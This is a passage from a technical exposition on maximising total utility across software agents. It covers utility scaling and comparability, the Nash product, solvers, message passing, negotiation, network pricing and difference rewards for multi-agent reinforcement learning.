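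Starting points do affect what a designer can report about the total. Giving A everything yields 36 and giving B everything yields 12, so the first seems three times as good. With 100 added to B's utility, the totals are 136 and 112, and the first is only 21% higher. The order is the same, but the ratio is not meaningful because it depends on the starting points. Shilov and colleagues prove that ratios of differences stay the same whatever the offsets and the common scale, so the step from 12 to 24 remains as large as the step from 24 to 36.

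### Water rights, commuters and tolls

Irrigation is their example of the cardinal non-comparable level. A regulator knows that more water helps every farmer, but the benefit depends on crops, land, season and rainfall, and the regulator can't compare it across farms. Farmer i gains qᵢxᵢ from an amount of water xᵢ, where qᵢ is unknown, and the benchmark is receiving no water. Farmers also hold different water rights, so Shilov and colleagues drop anonymity and use those rights as the exponents cᵢ in the Nash product:

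(q₁x₁)^c₁ × (q₂x₂)^c₂ × …

The unknown qᵢ multiply this product by a constant, so they don't affect the best division. Each farmer's share of the water equals their share of the rights. With 90 units of water and rights of 2 and 1, the farmers receive 60 and 30 units, whatever they grow. Maximising an unweighted sum would send all the water to the farmer with the highest qᵢ, which would require knowing the qᵢ.

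Many places already divide water in proportion to rights, but the assumptions that support this practice are fairly strict. The gain has to be proportional to the water received, and the regulator has to leave out the costs that farmers pay at the start of each season. Counting those costs would make the answer depend on the unknown qᵢ again. The theorem allows any positive exponents, so it does not justify the water rights themselves.

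The second case has 80 commuters. Forty long-distance commuters drive a first stretch of road and then join forty short-distance commuters on a second stretch, which has a fast link and a slow link. Everyone's delay is measurable in minutes, but Shilov and colleagues show that three levels of comparability are still arguable:

- With comparable units, the designer minimises total delay, and it doesn't matter which commuters get the fast link.
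- With full comparability, on the grounds that everyone has 24 hours in a day, the designer can add a penalty for the longest delay. The weight on the penalty determines how far the second stretch compensates long-distance commuters for their time on the first.
- One can also argue that delays are not comparable, because some people accept a long commute in return for a larger house. The benchmark is then the traffic that results when everyone chooses their own route, and the designer maximises the product of the savings. Each commuter ends up using the fast link half the time.

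The disagreement is more about fairness than measurement. Calling the delays non-comparable amounts to deciding that a long commute is the commuter's own responsibility. Shilov and colleagues accept that limited comparability can encode a view about fairness. Anyone who holds such a view needs to defend it as a claim about fairness, because a technical label can make it look like a fact about the data.

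How a toll is judged can depend heavily on the decision. Engineers often use the price of anarchy, which is the worst total cost that can result when travellers choose for themselves, divided by the lowest possible total. This is a ratio of levels, so it depends on where the cost scale has its zero. If selfish routing takes 12 minutes on average and the best routing takes 9, the ratio is 1.33. Adding a 30-minute access road that everyone must use changes no one's choice of route, but the ratio becomes 42/39, or 1.08. Changing units can also alter the ratio. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) examines a game in which rescaling one player's utility changes the utilitarian ratio but not the Nash ratio.

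Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, measure each traveller's saving compared with the highest cost at which that person would still travel. They then divide the best possible welfare by the welfare that selfish routing produces, so lower values are better. For two travellers, one who cares more about time and one who cares more about distance and money, the results were:

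| Measure of welfare | No toll | Toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Nash product | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Max-min | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The toll makes routing less efficient by the first measure, more efficient by the second, and no different by the third. The measures disagreed in a similar way in a simulation of Zurich with 14,178 trips. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre clearly improved efficiency as measured by the total, but not by the other two measures. Under max-min, no toll in the tested range did better than having none. These tolls are far below any real charge, so the simulation is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to policy.

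Using the highest acceptable cost as a benchmark weakens the case for the sum. Savings measured from a benchmark share a zero as well as a unit, so comparable units then permit a family of rules ranging from the sum through the Nash product to max-min. Comparable units single out the sum only if the designer also requires full independence.

### Putting every agent on the same range

A designer can rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst available outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. The unit and zero point of the agent's original scale then no longer affect the result. Economists call maximising the sum of these rescaled utilities relative utilitarianism.

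In the computing-time example, A's rescaled utility is x/12 and B's is 1 − x/12. These add up to 1 for every x, so all thirteen divisions tie. Rescaling removes the effect of B's choice of scale, but if A really does gain three times as much as B from each unit of computing time, it removes that difference too.

Range normalisation also violates independence, as an example from Hall and colleagues demonstrates. Two agents face three outcomes, and the numbers are costs, so lower is better:

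| Outcome | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 4 |
| y | 4 | 2 |
| z | 3 | 3 |

Each agent's costs run from 2 to 4, a range of 2. Dividing by the range gives x a score of 2/2 + 4/2 = 3 and y the same, so they tie. If only the costs of z change, to 1 for agent 1 and 8 for agent 2, then agent 1's costs run from 1 to 4 and agent 2's from 2 to 8, so the ranges are 3 and 6. The score of x becomes 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3, and that of y becomes 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3. Outcome x now wins, although neither agent's cost has changed in x or y.

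Agent 2's range grew more than agent 1's, so a unit of cost to agent 2 now counts half as much as a unit of cost to agent 1. In a running system, the available outcomes change all the time. A machine failure that adds one terrible option for an agent would reduce the weight of everything else that agent cares about, and anyone who can add or alter options can do the same on purpose.

The designer can avoid this by fixing the best and worst outcomes in advance. The weights are then stable, but the designer must assume that going from worst to best matters equally for every agent. Utility would run from 0 to 1 both for the program that clears old files and for the agent that books a patient's scan.

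The Nash product also relaxes independence, but only for a single benchmark, which makes the dependence easier to see and defend. The benchmark still has a large effect. If B already owned four of the twelve units and could keep them without a deal, the product of gains would be 3x(8 − x), and the best division would be four units for A and eight for B, compared with six each when both start with nothing.

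### Utility monsters

In 1974, Nozick described the extreme case of a utility monster, which gains far more from every resource than others lose by giving it up. Maximising total utility would require everyone else to give the monster everything they have. Nozick meant this as a moral objection, and he assumed that the monster's gains were real.

A programmer can write, in one line of code, a utility function that rises by the same amount with every unit, and A is already a mild example. The case seems remote because people usually reach a point where they want no more.

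Suppose an agent C joins the system with a utility of 300 per unit. C's work might be a hundred times as valuable as A's, or C's programmer might have counted in cents where A's counted in dollars, so that C's true value per unit is also 3. The solver receives the same two utility functions in both cases, so it gives C everything either way. Watching C's behaviour wouldn't help, because the scale of an agent's utilities doesn't affect its choices. Deliberate exaggeration has the same effect, but here everyone may have been honest.

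If two people with similar injuries react in similar ways, it is reasonable to think that they suffer about equally, because of what people have in common. Two programs needn't share anything that would support such an inference, so the designer has to find out how much a unit of C's score benefits someone. The documentation may explain this. A price can also help. If C's owner refuses to pay more than three dollars for a unit of time, the 300 was probably in cents, although the owner might also refuse because they have little money.

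The Nash product would give A and C six units each in both cases. This protects A from a badly scaled function, but it would also halve C's share if C were routing ambulances and the 300 were accurate. The strength of Nozick's utility monster objection depends on what the monster's utility represents. The objection is much weaker in the ambulance case, where most people would want C to have whatever it needs.

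### Money, time and throughput as common units

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) define agents' utilities as having a common unit when there is some change to the outcome, available in different amounts, such that t units of it raise every agent's utility by exactly t. For example, if each agent's utility is the dollar value of its computing time plus the dollars it holds, giving every agent t more dollars raises every utility by t.

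For each agent, more of such a unit must be better, and adding the same amount of it to two outcomes must never reverse the agent's preference between them. Money fails the second condition when wealth changes what people want. For example, a research group might prefer a cheap, slow machine to an expensive, fast one, but reverse its choice after winning a grant. Caradonna and Raines prove that, where a common unit exists, a planner must maximise the plain sum if they use only comparisons in that unit, treat individuals alike, and meet the Pareto and independence conditions.

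Their definition establishes consistency, but a designer needs more than that. In the original example, giving A a third of a unit of time and B one unit raises each agent's utility by 1. After the change to B's scale, giving A a third of a unit and B a quarter of a unit does the same. Both versions have a common unit, but they lead to opposite allocations. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that several units may be valid, each with its own total, and that choosing between them takes further economic or moral judgement.

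For agents that maximise expected utility, Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product are all sums of comparable utilities, and differ only in the unit. For the Nash product, one unit is an increase that multiplies an agent's gain by a fixed factor, which is the same for every agent. The Nash product therefore compares agents' utilities, because it counts a doubling of A's gain as equal to a doubling of B's.

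Money is easiest to defend as a unit when the agents represent firms that care about profit and the sums are small relative to their wealth, and harder to defend when the agents represent people. Transport planners convert travel time into money using each group's value of time, but Shilov and colleagues warn in their toll study that relying on this alone can oversimplify social welfare. If an hour is worth 60 francs to a business traveller and 15 to someone on holiday, saving the business traveller an hour raises the total in francs even if three holidaymakers each lose an hour. The difference between the two values may partly reflect urgency, but it also reflects income.

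A more refined monetary measure doesn't solve the problem. Economists sometimes measure a household's welfare by the money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. Caradonna and Raines construct a case where two tax reforms raise equal revenue, but adding up these amounts ranks the reforms in the opposite order to adding up comparable utilities.

Measuring utility in minutes avoids the bias towards high earners and suits a system whose main effect on people is delay. A constant error in a person's record, such as a walk to the station that the system doesn't know about, cancels out when the system compares total utilities, though it would distort max-min. Minutes don't capture urgency, since ten minutes can matter far more to someone with a train to catch.

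By Hall and colleagues' test, a designer can add up a measured quantity in place of utility only if each agent's true utility equals that quantity times a constant shared by all agents, plus an offset that may differ between them. Throughput meets this condition when the agents do the same kind of work for the same purpose, like the two agents rendering one film. The condition is also a reasonable assumption for identical rooftop solar systems on the same tariff when a grid operator has to cut their output. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) examines this application at different levels of comparability.

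Hall and colleagues use video frame rate as a stand-in for utility in their wireless simulation, but it probably fails the test, because going from 5 to 10 frames per second surely matters more to a viewer than going from 25 to 30. Data rates on a shared network are also doubtful, because one flow may carry the traffic of a single user and another that of a thousand, and the operator often doesn't know which.

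## Computing the maximum by solver, by negotiation and by prices

Once the utilities can sensibly be added, the system still has to find the allocation with the largest total. This is trivial for the twelve units of computing time, because every unit is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. It becomes hard when items are useful only in combination, or when no single machine has all the utilities. A central solver can collect the utilities and compute the answer, the agents can trade with each other, or the system can set prices and let each agent decide how much to use.

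### A central solver

The welfare maximisation problem is to find an allocation of indivisible items that maximises the agents' total utility. Auction researchers call this winner determination, because the utilities can be bids and the solution determines which bids win.

The problem is easy if utilities are additive, meaning that an agent's utility for a bundle is the sum of its utilities for the items in it. The solver gives each item to the agent that values it most.

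The maximum is difficult to compute when the value of an item to an agent depends on which other items it gets. For example, a job may need both a processor and a graphics card, so that either one alone is worth nothing to the agent. The solver then has to consider whole bundles. Fifty items form more than 10¹⁵ bundles, too many for an agent to list its utility for each, and ten agents can divide the items in 10⁵⁰ ways.

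A good algorithm doesn't check every division, but the problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known. The problem is still NP-hard even if every agent wants just one particular bundle, worth 1 if the agent gets all of it and 0 otherwise. The solver must then satisfy as many agents as it can without giving any item to two of them. Unless P = NP, meaning that fast methods exist for the whole family, no fast algorithm for this case can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the maximum, such as a tenth.

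These are worst cases, and typical ones can be much easier. In 2006, Endriss and colleagues reported that algorithms for auctions with bids on bundles already performed reasonably well in practice.

Better guarantees exist when items bring diminishing gains, meaning that an item never adds more utility to a bundle than to part of that bundle. For example, a second backup server is usually worth less than the first. The problem remains NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm always achieves at least half the maximum. It takes the items in any order and gives each one to the agent whose utility it raises most.

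Suppose there are two machines and two agents. Agent A has a job that can run on either machine, agent B has a job that can run only on the first, and each job is worth 1. The best allocation gives the first machine to B and the second to A, for a total of 2. A greedy solver that starts with the first machine gains 1 whichever agent gets it, so it may give the machine to A. The second machine is then useless to both agents, and the total is 1. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan proved in 2001 that the greedy total is never less than half the maximum. Roughly, if an item adds v to the greedy total, no other agent would have gained more than v from it at that point, so misplacing it loses at most about another v. The guarantee applies only to the total, not to each agent's share, and in this example the entire loss falls on B.

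In 2008 Jan Vondrák published a randomised algorithm that very probably achieves about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the maximum. A solver that can only ask what particular bundles are worth can't guarantee more unless the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of items. Feige and Vondrák got slightly past this limit by letting the solver ask which bundle an agent would buy at given prices, which is a more informative question.

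### Moving servers between applications

A solver needs to know what each resource is worth, but the people who run an online service rarely know what a server is worth to them. They have a better idea of what a fast response is worth. IBM researchers used this in their work on autonomic computing, meaning computer systems that manage themselves. Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, describe a prototype data centre that worked in four steps:

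1. An administrator writes a service-level utility function for each application, which might state how much money a given response time is worth.
2. Each application has a manager program, which forecasts demand and predicts the service that the application could provide with each possible number of servers.
3. The manager converts these predictions into a utility for each number of servers and sends the list to a central program, the arbiter.
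4. The arbiter chooses the division of servers with the largest sum of utilities, and repeats the calculation as demand changes.

The arbiter needs no information about web pages or response times, so administrators can add a new kind of application without changing the arbiter. The list is short when the servers are identical, because only their number matters. With several types of resource, the arbiter's problem is NP-hard in general. The design assumes that all the utility functions share a scale such as money, so whoever writes the functions has to make them comparable.

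The test had three servers and two applications, so the arbiter had only four divisions to compare. One application, a simulated share-trading site, had a utility of nearly 1,000 when responses took well under 30 milliseconds and close to zero when they took much longer. The other ran batch jobs, which had a much lower value. At low demand, the trading site needed one server and the batch jobs got two. As demand rose, the arbiter moved a second server to the trading site. At the peak, even three servers could not make the site fast enough to earn any utility, so the arbiter gave all three to the batch jobs. The trading site got them back when demand fell.

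This allocation was correct for the utility functions the arbiter had, because a server that can produce only slow responses is wasted if slow responses are worth nothing. But the site lost its servers at its busiest moment, and an administrator who wrote such a function might have meant only that slow responses were bad, not that they were as bad as no response. When the researchers raised the threshold from 30 to 40 milliseconds, three servers were enough to earn some utility at the next peak.

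Walsh and colleagues expected that people would often struggle to express their utilities for a complex system. They also left out the business a company loses while a server switches between applications. Related IBM work looked for easier or better ways to estimate utilities. Boutilier, Das and colleagues, in *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*, had the system request utilities step by step, so that applications didn't have to compute the whole list in advance. Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2005), in *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems*, compared a model based on queueing theory with reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of servers from experience. Kephart and Das (2007), in *Achieving Self-Management via Utility Functions*, built utility functions into two commercial products, although they too reported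 results from a prototype data centre.

### Passing messages between neighbours

The agents can also find the maximum without a centre. In distributed constraint optimisation, each agent controls one or more variables, such as when to run a job, and the total is a sum of local terms, each depending on a few of these variables. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2016) sets out the usual assumptions that an agent knows only the terms that involve its own variables and communicates only with its neighbours, the agents that share those terms.

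Suppose three machines, P, Q and R, each run a job by day or by night. P shares equipment with Q, and Q shares other equipment with R, so the total has two terms:

| Term | Both by day | First by day, second by night | First by night, second by day | Both by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Q and R | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The DPOP algorithm arranges the agents in a tree, here with P at the top, Q below it and R at the bottom. According to *Solving Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems Using Logic Programming* (2017), each agent builds its message by adding the tables it has received from below to the terms it shares with agents above it. Then, for each combination of those agents' choices, it keeps only the best result it can achieve with its own choice.

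R tells Q that the best value of their shared term is 4 if Q runs by day and 8 if Q runs by night. If P runs by day, Q can achieve 2 + 4 = 6 by day or 5 + 8 = 13 by night. If P runs by night, Q can achieve 6 + 4 = 10 by day or 1 + 8 = 9 by night. Q therefore sends P the best total for each of P's choices, 13 for day and 10 for night. P chooses day and passes its decision down the tree, so Q chooses night and then R chooses day. If P and Q had considered only their own shared term, they would have chosen the option worth 6, and the total would have been at most 10.

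DPOP uses few messages, but they can be very large. R's table has two entries because it depends only on Q. A table that depends on six agents with ten options each has a million entries. Another algorithm, ADOPT, uses much less memory and smaller messages, but the number of messages can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Since the problem is NP-hard, exponential growth of some kind is probably unavoidable for any algorithm that guarantees the maximum.

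Many systems use local search, which takes less computation. Each agent changes its own choice whenever this improves the terms it can see. Local search can get stuck below the maximum. For example, if P runs by night, Q by day and R by night, the total is 10. Changing P alone would lower it to 6, Q alone to 3, and R alone to 7, so no agent moves, although changing all three together would raise the total to 13.

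Fioretto and colleagues note that most of this research assumes fully cooperative agents. The method therefore fits a team better than a group of rival owners, who may have reasons to send false tables. Letting one agent solve the problem for a group of neighbours is usually faster, but it reduces privacy because that agent sees the others' terms.

*AgentsNet* (2025) gives this kind of task to language models. Each model receives a task and the names of its neighbours, exchanges messages with them for a fixed number of rounds, and then answers. One task is to form pairs of neighbours. When the aim is to form as many pairs as possible, this is a simple case of maximising a total, with one point for each pair.

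Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tested whether classical algorithms could help LLM agents coordinate. Some agents received only a description of the task, some received a partial outline of an algorithm, and some received the whole algorithm. Agents with a partial outline consistently did better than agents with none, and intermediate amounts of guidance worked best. Outlines of simple local rules helped more reliably than outlines of an exhaustive search, possibly because the search requires agents to keep to a strict order and undo earlier choices. Llama agents often benefited from the guidance, while Qwen agents hardly responded to it.

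These benchmark problems were exactly defined, so an ordinary program can solve them by running the algorithm itself. Language models are more useful when people state the problem informally, and Rachmut and colleagues give this as a reason for combining them with algorithms.

### Trading until no deal is left

Suppose B owns all twelve units of computing time and both agents measure utility in dollars. Together, the units are worth $12 to B and $36 to A, so both gain if A buys them all for any price between those amounts. At $24, each gains $12. The sale raises total utility from $12 to $36, and the price doesn't affect this total because A pays exactly what B receives.

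Without payment, B would get nothing in return, so it refuses and the total stays at 12.

Endriss and colleagues prove that suitable payments can make a deal acceptable to every selfish agent exactly when the deal raises total utility. A deal is any move from one allocation to another, possibly with payments that sum to zero. An agent accepts if its gain in utility is more than it pays, or if it receives more than it loses. Adding up these conditions for all agents cancels the payments, so a deal that everyone accepts must raise the total. Conversely, if a deal raises the total, payments can divide the increase equally among the agents, so all of them gain. In the example the total rises by 24, and an equal division gives the price of 24.

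Any sequence of such deals therefore ends at the maximum total. Trading must stop, because there are only finitely many allocations and every deal raises the total. It can't stop below the maximum, because moving to the best allocation would still raise the total, and some set of payments would make that move acceptable to everyone. No early deal can make the maximum unreachable, so the order of the deals doesn't matter. Agents that run out of time still keep the improvements they have made.

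But the last deal may be very complicated. In an example from Endriss and colleagues, agent 1 owns two items:

| Bundle | Utility to agent 1 | Utility to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First item only | 2 | 3 |
| Second item only | 3 | 3 |
| Both items | 7 | 8 |

Agent 1 loses 4 if it sells only the first item, or 5 if it sells only the second, and agent 2 gains 3 in either case. No price makes either sale worthwhile for both agents, but both gain if agent 2 buys the two items together for 7.5. Agents that trade one item at a time would never reach the maximum.

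Larger deals can be necessary in the same way. Endriss and colleagues consider any deal that doesn't split into unrelated deals between separate groups, however many agents and items it involves. They show how to choose utilities so that the allocation after the deal has the highest total and the one before it has the second highest. The full deal is then the only improvement available, so a protocol that limits the size or shape of deals will miss the maximum in some cases. Trading doesn't avoid the difficulty a solver faces, because the agents have to search for the deal.

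With additive utilities, one-item deals are enough to reach the maximum. If the total is below the maximum, some agent holds an item that another agent values more, and selling it to the other agent raises the total. A could therefore buy the twelve units separately, each for between 1 and 3 dollars.

The theorem also assumes that agents never run out of money. If A had only 10 dollars, it could buy at most nine units, because B wants more than a dollar for each. A would then have a utility of 27 and B would have 3 from its remaining units, for a total of 30. Endriss and colleagues think assuming unlimited funds may be reasonable when agents subcontract tasks but questionable for resource allocation. They also assume that agents don't understate their interest to get better terms. Doing so can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides.

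Without payments, negotiation is guaranteed in general only to reach a Pareto optimal outcome, and only if agents accept deals that leave them no worse off. If utilities are additive and every item is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent, negotiation also reaches the maximum total, because agents lose nothing by giving away items worth 0 to them.

More generous agents can do without payments. Nongaillard, Mathieu and Jaumard, in *A Multi-Agent Resource Negotiation for the Utilitarian Social Welfare*, simulated between 50 and 200 agents, with ten items per agent. Some agents accepted any transaction that raised total utility. Two agents can check whether a transaction does so from their own utilities alone, because nobody else's bundle changes. Selfish agents swapped items only when both gained. The table shows how far the final total fell short of the maximum.

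| Rule | Every agent can contact every other | Each agent can contact about half the others |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts that raise the total | 0% | 0.3–1.3% |
| One-for-one swaps that raise the total | 0.6–0.9% | 1.2–3.4% |
| One-for-one swaps that benefit both agents | 1.2–2.2% | 2.3–6.1% |

The theory predicts the zero, because the simulation used additive utilities, for which one-item transfers are enough to reach the maximum. It is more surprising that selfish swaps lost so little, but the problems were randomly generated and everyone had something to trade. In the twelve-unit example, A has nothing to offer, so selfish swaps would leave the total at a third of the maximum.

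The guarantee that no early deal does lasting harm also depends on agents being able to trade an item again later. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) study negotiations in which players make two-party deals about actions that bind them permanently, and no one pays compensation. Some goals bring a payoff only when several players all do their part. Some of the test cases come from position papers in a climate negotiation exercise.

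Each player pursues its own payoff, but the benchmark scores a method by how much it raises the total payoff compared with no negotiation. Benac and colleagues compared methods in which players considered only immediate payoffs, assumed good outcomes would happen anyway, or prepared for harmful commitments by others. None was best in every type of game. For instance, a player that considers only immediate payoffs has no reason to accept a loss on the first step towards a goal that yields a payoff only when complete.

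### Setting prices

Computer networks have too many users and too little time for bargaining. In the late 1990s, researchers showed how to maximise total utility across a network by adjusting prices, an approach known as network utility maximisation. *Optimization Flow Control—I* (Low and Lapsley, 1999) models sources that send data over shared links of limited capacity. Each source's utility rises with its sending rate, with diminishing returns. The aim is to maximise the sum of these utilities without overloading any link.

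Suppose A and B share a link with a capacity of 12. A's utility from a rate of x is 3 log x, and B's utility from a rate of y is log y. At a price of p per unit, A chooses the x that maximises 3 log x − px. At that rate, A's marginal utility, 3/x, equals the price, so A asks for 3/p. By the same reasoning, B asks for 1/p.

| Price per unit | A asks for | B asks for | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|
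| 1/2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

At a price of 1/2, a third of the capacity is idle, and at 1/4, demand exceeds capacity. At 1/3, demand equals capacity, and the resulting rates give the largest total utility. Each agent would then value a little more bandwidth at 1/3 per unit, so moving some from one to the other can't raise the total. That total is about 7.7, compared with 7.2 if each agent had 6 units. B keeps a share because, under a logarithmic utility function, its first units are extremely valuable to it.

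The link can find the right price without knowing either utility function. It repeatedly applies the rule

new price = old price + step × (demand − capacity)

and never lets the price fall below zero. With a step of 0.01 and a starting price of 0.5, the price moves to 0.46, 0.43 and 0.40, and gradually approaches 1/3. With a step of 0.1, it falls at once to 0.1, where demand is 40. The next price is 2.9, where demand is only 1.4, and the price keeps swinging. Low and Lapsley prove that the method converges if the step is small enough. The step has to be smaller when paths are long, when many sources share a link, or when demand is very sensitive to price.

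In a larger network, each link sets its own price and each source responds to the sum of the prices along its path. A link needs only the total traffic through it to set its price. Low and Lapsley also prove convergence when messages arrive late and machines update at different times, as long as the gaps between updates have a fixed upper limit and the step is small enough.

A test of the method used two connected PCs and three sources that started 40 seconds apart. The rates adjusted as sources joined and left, and stayed close to the calculated optimum. When one source had twice the utility of the others, it received twice the bandwidth. The test network was very small, and the basic version of the method could not run on the Internet because it requires links and sources to exchange explicit prices and rates. In later versions, the links estimated traffic locally and signalled congestion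 by setting a single bit in passing packets.

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan had studied the same objective a year earlier in *Rate control in communication networks* (1998). In one form of their approach, users decide how much to pay and the network divides the bandwidth in proportion. If A offers 3 and B offers 1, the link gives them 9 and 3 units, again at a price of 1/3 per unit. According to *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, a reading list from the Internet research centre ICIR, such an allocation can be achieved by simple rules like those in TCP, the protocol that controls the sending rate of much Internet traffic. A network can therefore approach a maximum of this kind without anyone computing it centrally.

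The division that maximises the total depends on the utility functions. Low and Lapsley show that almost any set of rates that fills the links is optimal for some choice of these functions. In the example, replacing the 3 with a 1 gives A and B six units each. An operator who chooses the functions is therefore choosing the shares. If all sources have the same function, those whose paths cross more links tend to get less, because each unit they send uses capacity on more links.

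Prices work less well for items that agents can't divide. Suppose one agent needs two machines together and values the pair at 3, while another needs only one machine, either one, and values it at 2. The best allocation gives both machines to the first agent, for a total of 3. The second agent will buy a machine unless each costs at least 2, but then the pair costs at least 4 and the first agent won't buy it, so no prices support the best allocation. Suitable prices do exist if raising the price of one item never reduces an agent's demand for another, and a solver can then find the maximum quickly.

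The linear utilities from the original example also create a problem for the price rule. A wants as much time as possible at any price below 3 and none at any price above it, so a small price change around 3 can make demand jump. Low and Lapsley avoid this by requiring the gain from each extra unit to fall as the rate rises.

### What each method requires

| Method | What agents reveal | Main cost | When it reaches the maximum |
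|---|---|---|---|
| Central solver | Their utilities for many bundles, to the solver | The solver's search | If the search finishes |
| Message passing (DPOP) | Tables of best values, to the agent above them | Very large messages | If memory and time suffice |
| Deals with payments | Offers, to their trading partners | Finding complicated deals | If agents have enough money and can make any deal that benefits all participants |
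| Link prices | How much they want at the current price | Many rounds of adjustment | If resources are divisible, gains diminish and the step is small |

A central solver is usually the simplest choice when one organisation owns all the agents and the problem is small. It also needs the simplest communication, since agents report once and receive an answer. However, rival owners may not agree on whom to trust to run it. Prices suit very large systems with a divisible resource, and negotiation suits agents that already own things and can refuse a deal.

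Decentralised methods can still reveal private information. If an observer knows that A's utility is logarithmic and sees A ask for 9 units at a price of 1/3, the observer can multiply the quantity by the price to recover the 3 in A's utility function. None of these methods ensures on its own that agents report honestly; that requires specially designed payments.

The choice of method also affects who ends up with the money. In the original example, the best allocation gives A all twelve units whichever method finds it. With a central solver and no payments, B gets nothing. If B owned the units and sold them to A, B would receive between 12 and 36 dollars. If the operator owned them and charged 2 dollars per unit, A would buy all twelve, the operator would receive 24 dollars, and B would again get nothing. The total is 36 in every case, because payments between the parties cancel out.

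## Training agents to serve the total

The methods described so far assume that each agent knows what an outcome is worth to it, but many agents have to learn this from experience. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that have earned it more reward. A designer who trains a whole system this way has to choose each agent's reward.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked which individual rewards will produce a high total if every agent becomes good at increasing its own reward. They had in mind systems too large for one program to control, such as communication networks and groups of satellites. They also noted that the designer of such a system has more freedom than an economic regulator, who can only add penalties or incentives to interests that people already have. Someone who trains all the agents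 chooses their goals from scratch, and so needs no auction or similar procedure to make them report honestly.

### Why the total makes a weak reward

The simplest choice is a team reward, which gives every agent the total utility as its reward. This is correct in principle, because an agent can then increase its reward only by increasing the total. But in a large system, each agent's own effect on the total is hard to detect among the effects of all the others.

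Suppose an agent is comparing two actions, one of which adds 1 more to the total than the other. Its teammates are experimenting too, and each one's contribution varies independently from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. With one teammate, the agent needs about 8 trials of each action to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5. With 100 teammates, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 10, so the agent needs about 800 trials of each action. By then the teammates have probably changed their behaviour, so the early trials are out of date.

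Rewarding each agent for its own results gives it a much clearer signal, but it may then learn to get in the others' way. Wolpert and Tumer turned these two problems into two requirements:

- Rewards are factored if, whenever one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, that agent's reward rises exactly when the total rises.
- A reward is learnable to the extent that it depends on the agent's own action and not on what the others do.

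Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define learnability as, roughly, the change in an agent's reward when it switches action, divided by the variation caused by the other agents. A team reward is factored, but its learnability falls as the system grows. In general, no set of factored rewards can entirely remove the influence of the other agents, so the designer looks for one that removes as much of it as possible.

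### The difference reward

Write G for the total. Agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions except i's).

Dᵢ is factored because agent i's action does not appear in the second term, so if i changes its action while the others keep theirs, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G. Effects of the others' actions that do not depend on agent i appear in both terms and cancel. In the example with 100 teammates, the contributions add up, so all the variation cancels and one trial of each action is enough.

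Suppose two robots are both at a site worth 10, while a site worth 4 is empty. A site's value counts only once, however many robots visit it. The table shows each robot's reward under three schemes.

| Positions | Total | Equal split of each site | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the site worth 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| One at each site | 14 | 10 and 4 | 14 and 14 | 10 and 4 |

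If the robots split the value of a site they share, each gets 5 by staying and 4 by moving, so both stay. Under the difference reward, each gets 0 by staying, because the total would still be 10 without that robot. A robot that moves gets 14 − 10 = 4. One of them therefore moves, and the total rises to 14.

The equal split always adds up to the total, but it isn't factored, because moving lowers the robot's own reward from 5 to 4 while raising the total by 4. Difference rewards are factored but needn't add up to the total. When both robots are at the same site, they earn 10 together, yet each has a difference reward of 0. Difference rewards therefore serve as a training signal but would be a strange way to divide the proceeds between the robots' owners.

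Factored rewards also do not guarantee that agents reach the highest total. If both robots move at once, the total falls to 4 and each again gets 0. As with local search, agents can get stuck where only a joint change would raise the total. The three machines got stuck this way at 10, when the maximum was 13.

### Choosing what to subtract

To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs a formula for the total and a record of what every agent did. The second term removes the agent but holds the other agents' actions fixed, so the designer doesn't have to work out how they would have behaved without it. Wolpert and Tumer called this version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like without him.

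The designer can also compare the agent's action with some default action, and the choice of default matters. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 60 agents deciding which nights to go to a bar, where a night is dull if too few people come and unpleasant if too many do. In different versions, agents went out on between one and six nights a week. The results were:

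- The team reward did poorly in every version.
- A difference reward with staying at home as the default did well, with a slight decline as the number of nights rose.
- With going out every night as the default, results were poor when agents went out on only a few nights.
- With an average of the possible choices as the default, results were good throughout.

For agents that go out once a week, the stay-at-home version can be calculated from only the attendance on the night they chose, while the team reward requires the attendance on all seven nights.

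Another option, the "aristocrat utility", subtracts from the actual total the average total over all the actions the agent might have taken. If a robot chooses between the two sites at random while the other is at the site worth 10, the average total is 12. Staying then earns −2 and moving earns 2. Tumer and Wolpert tested this with up to 1,000 agents, each deciding whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, with the aim of making the set's errors cancel out. Agents with the team reward had difficulty learning. Those with the aristocrat utility did best, and at 1,000 agents they beat a simple search by a factor of about twenty. Results for the wonderful life version improved with the number of devices only about as fast as those for random selection.

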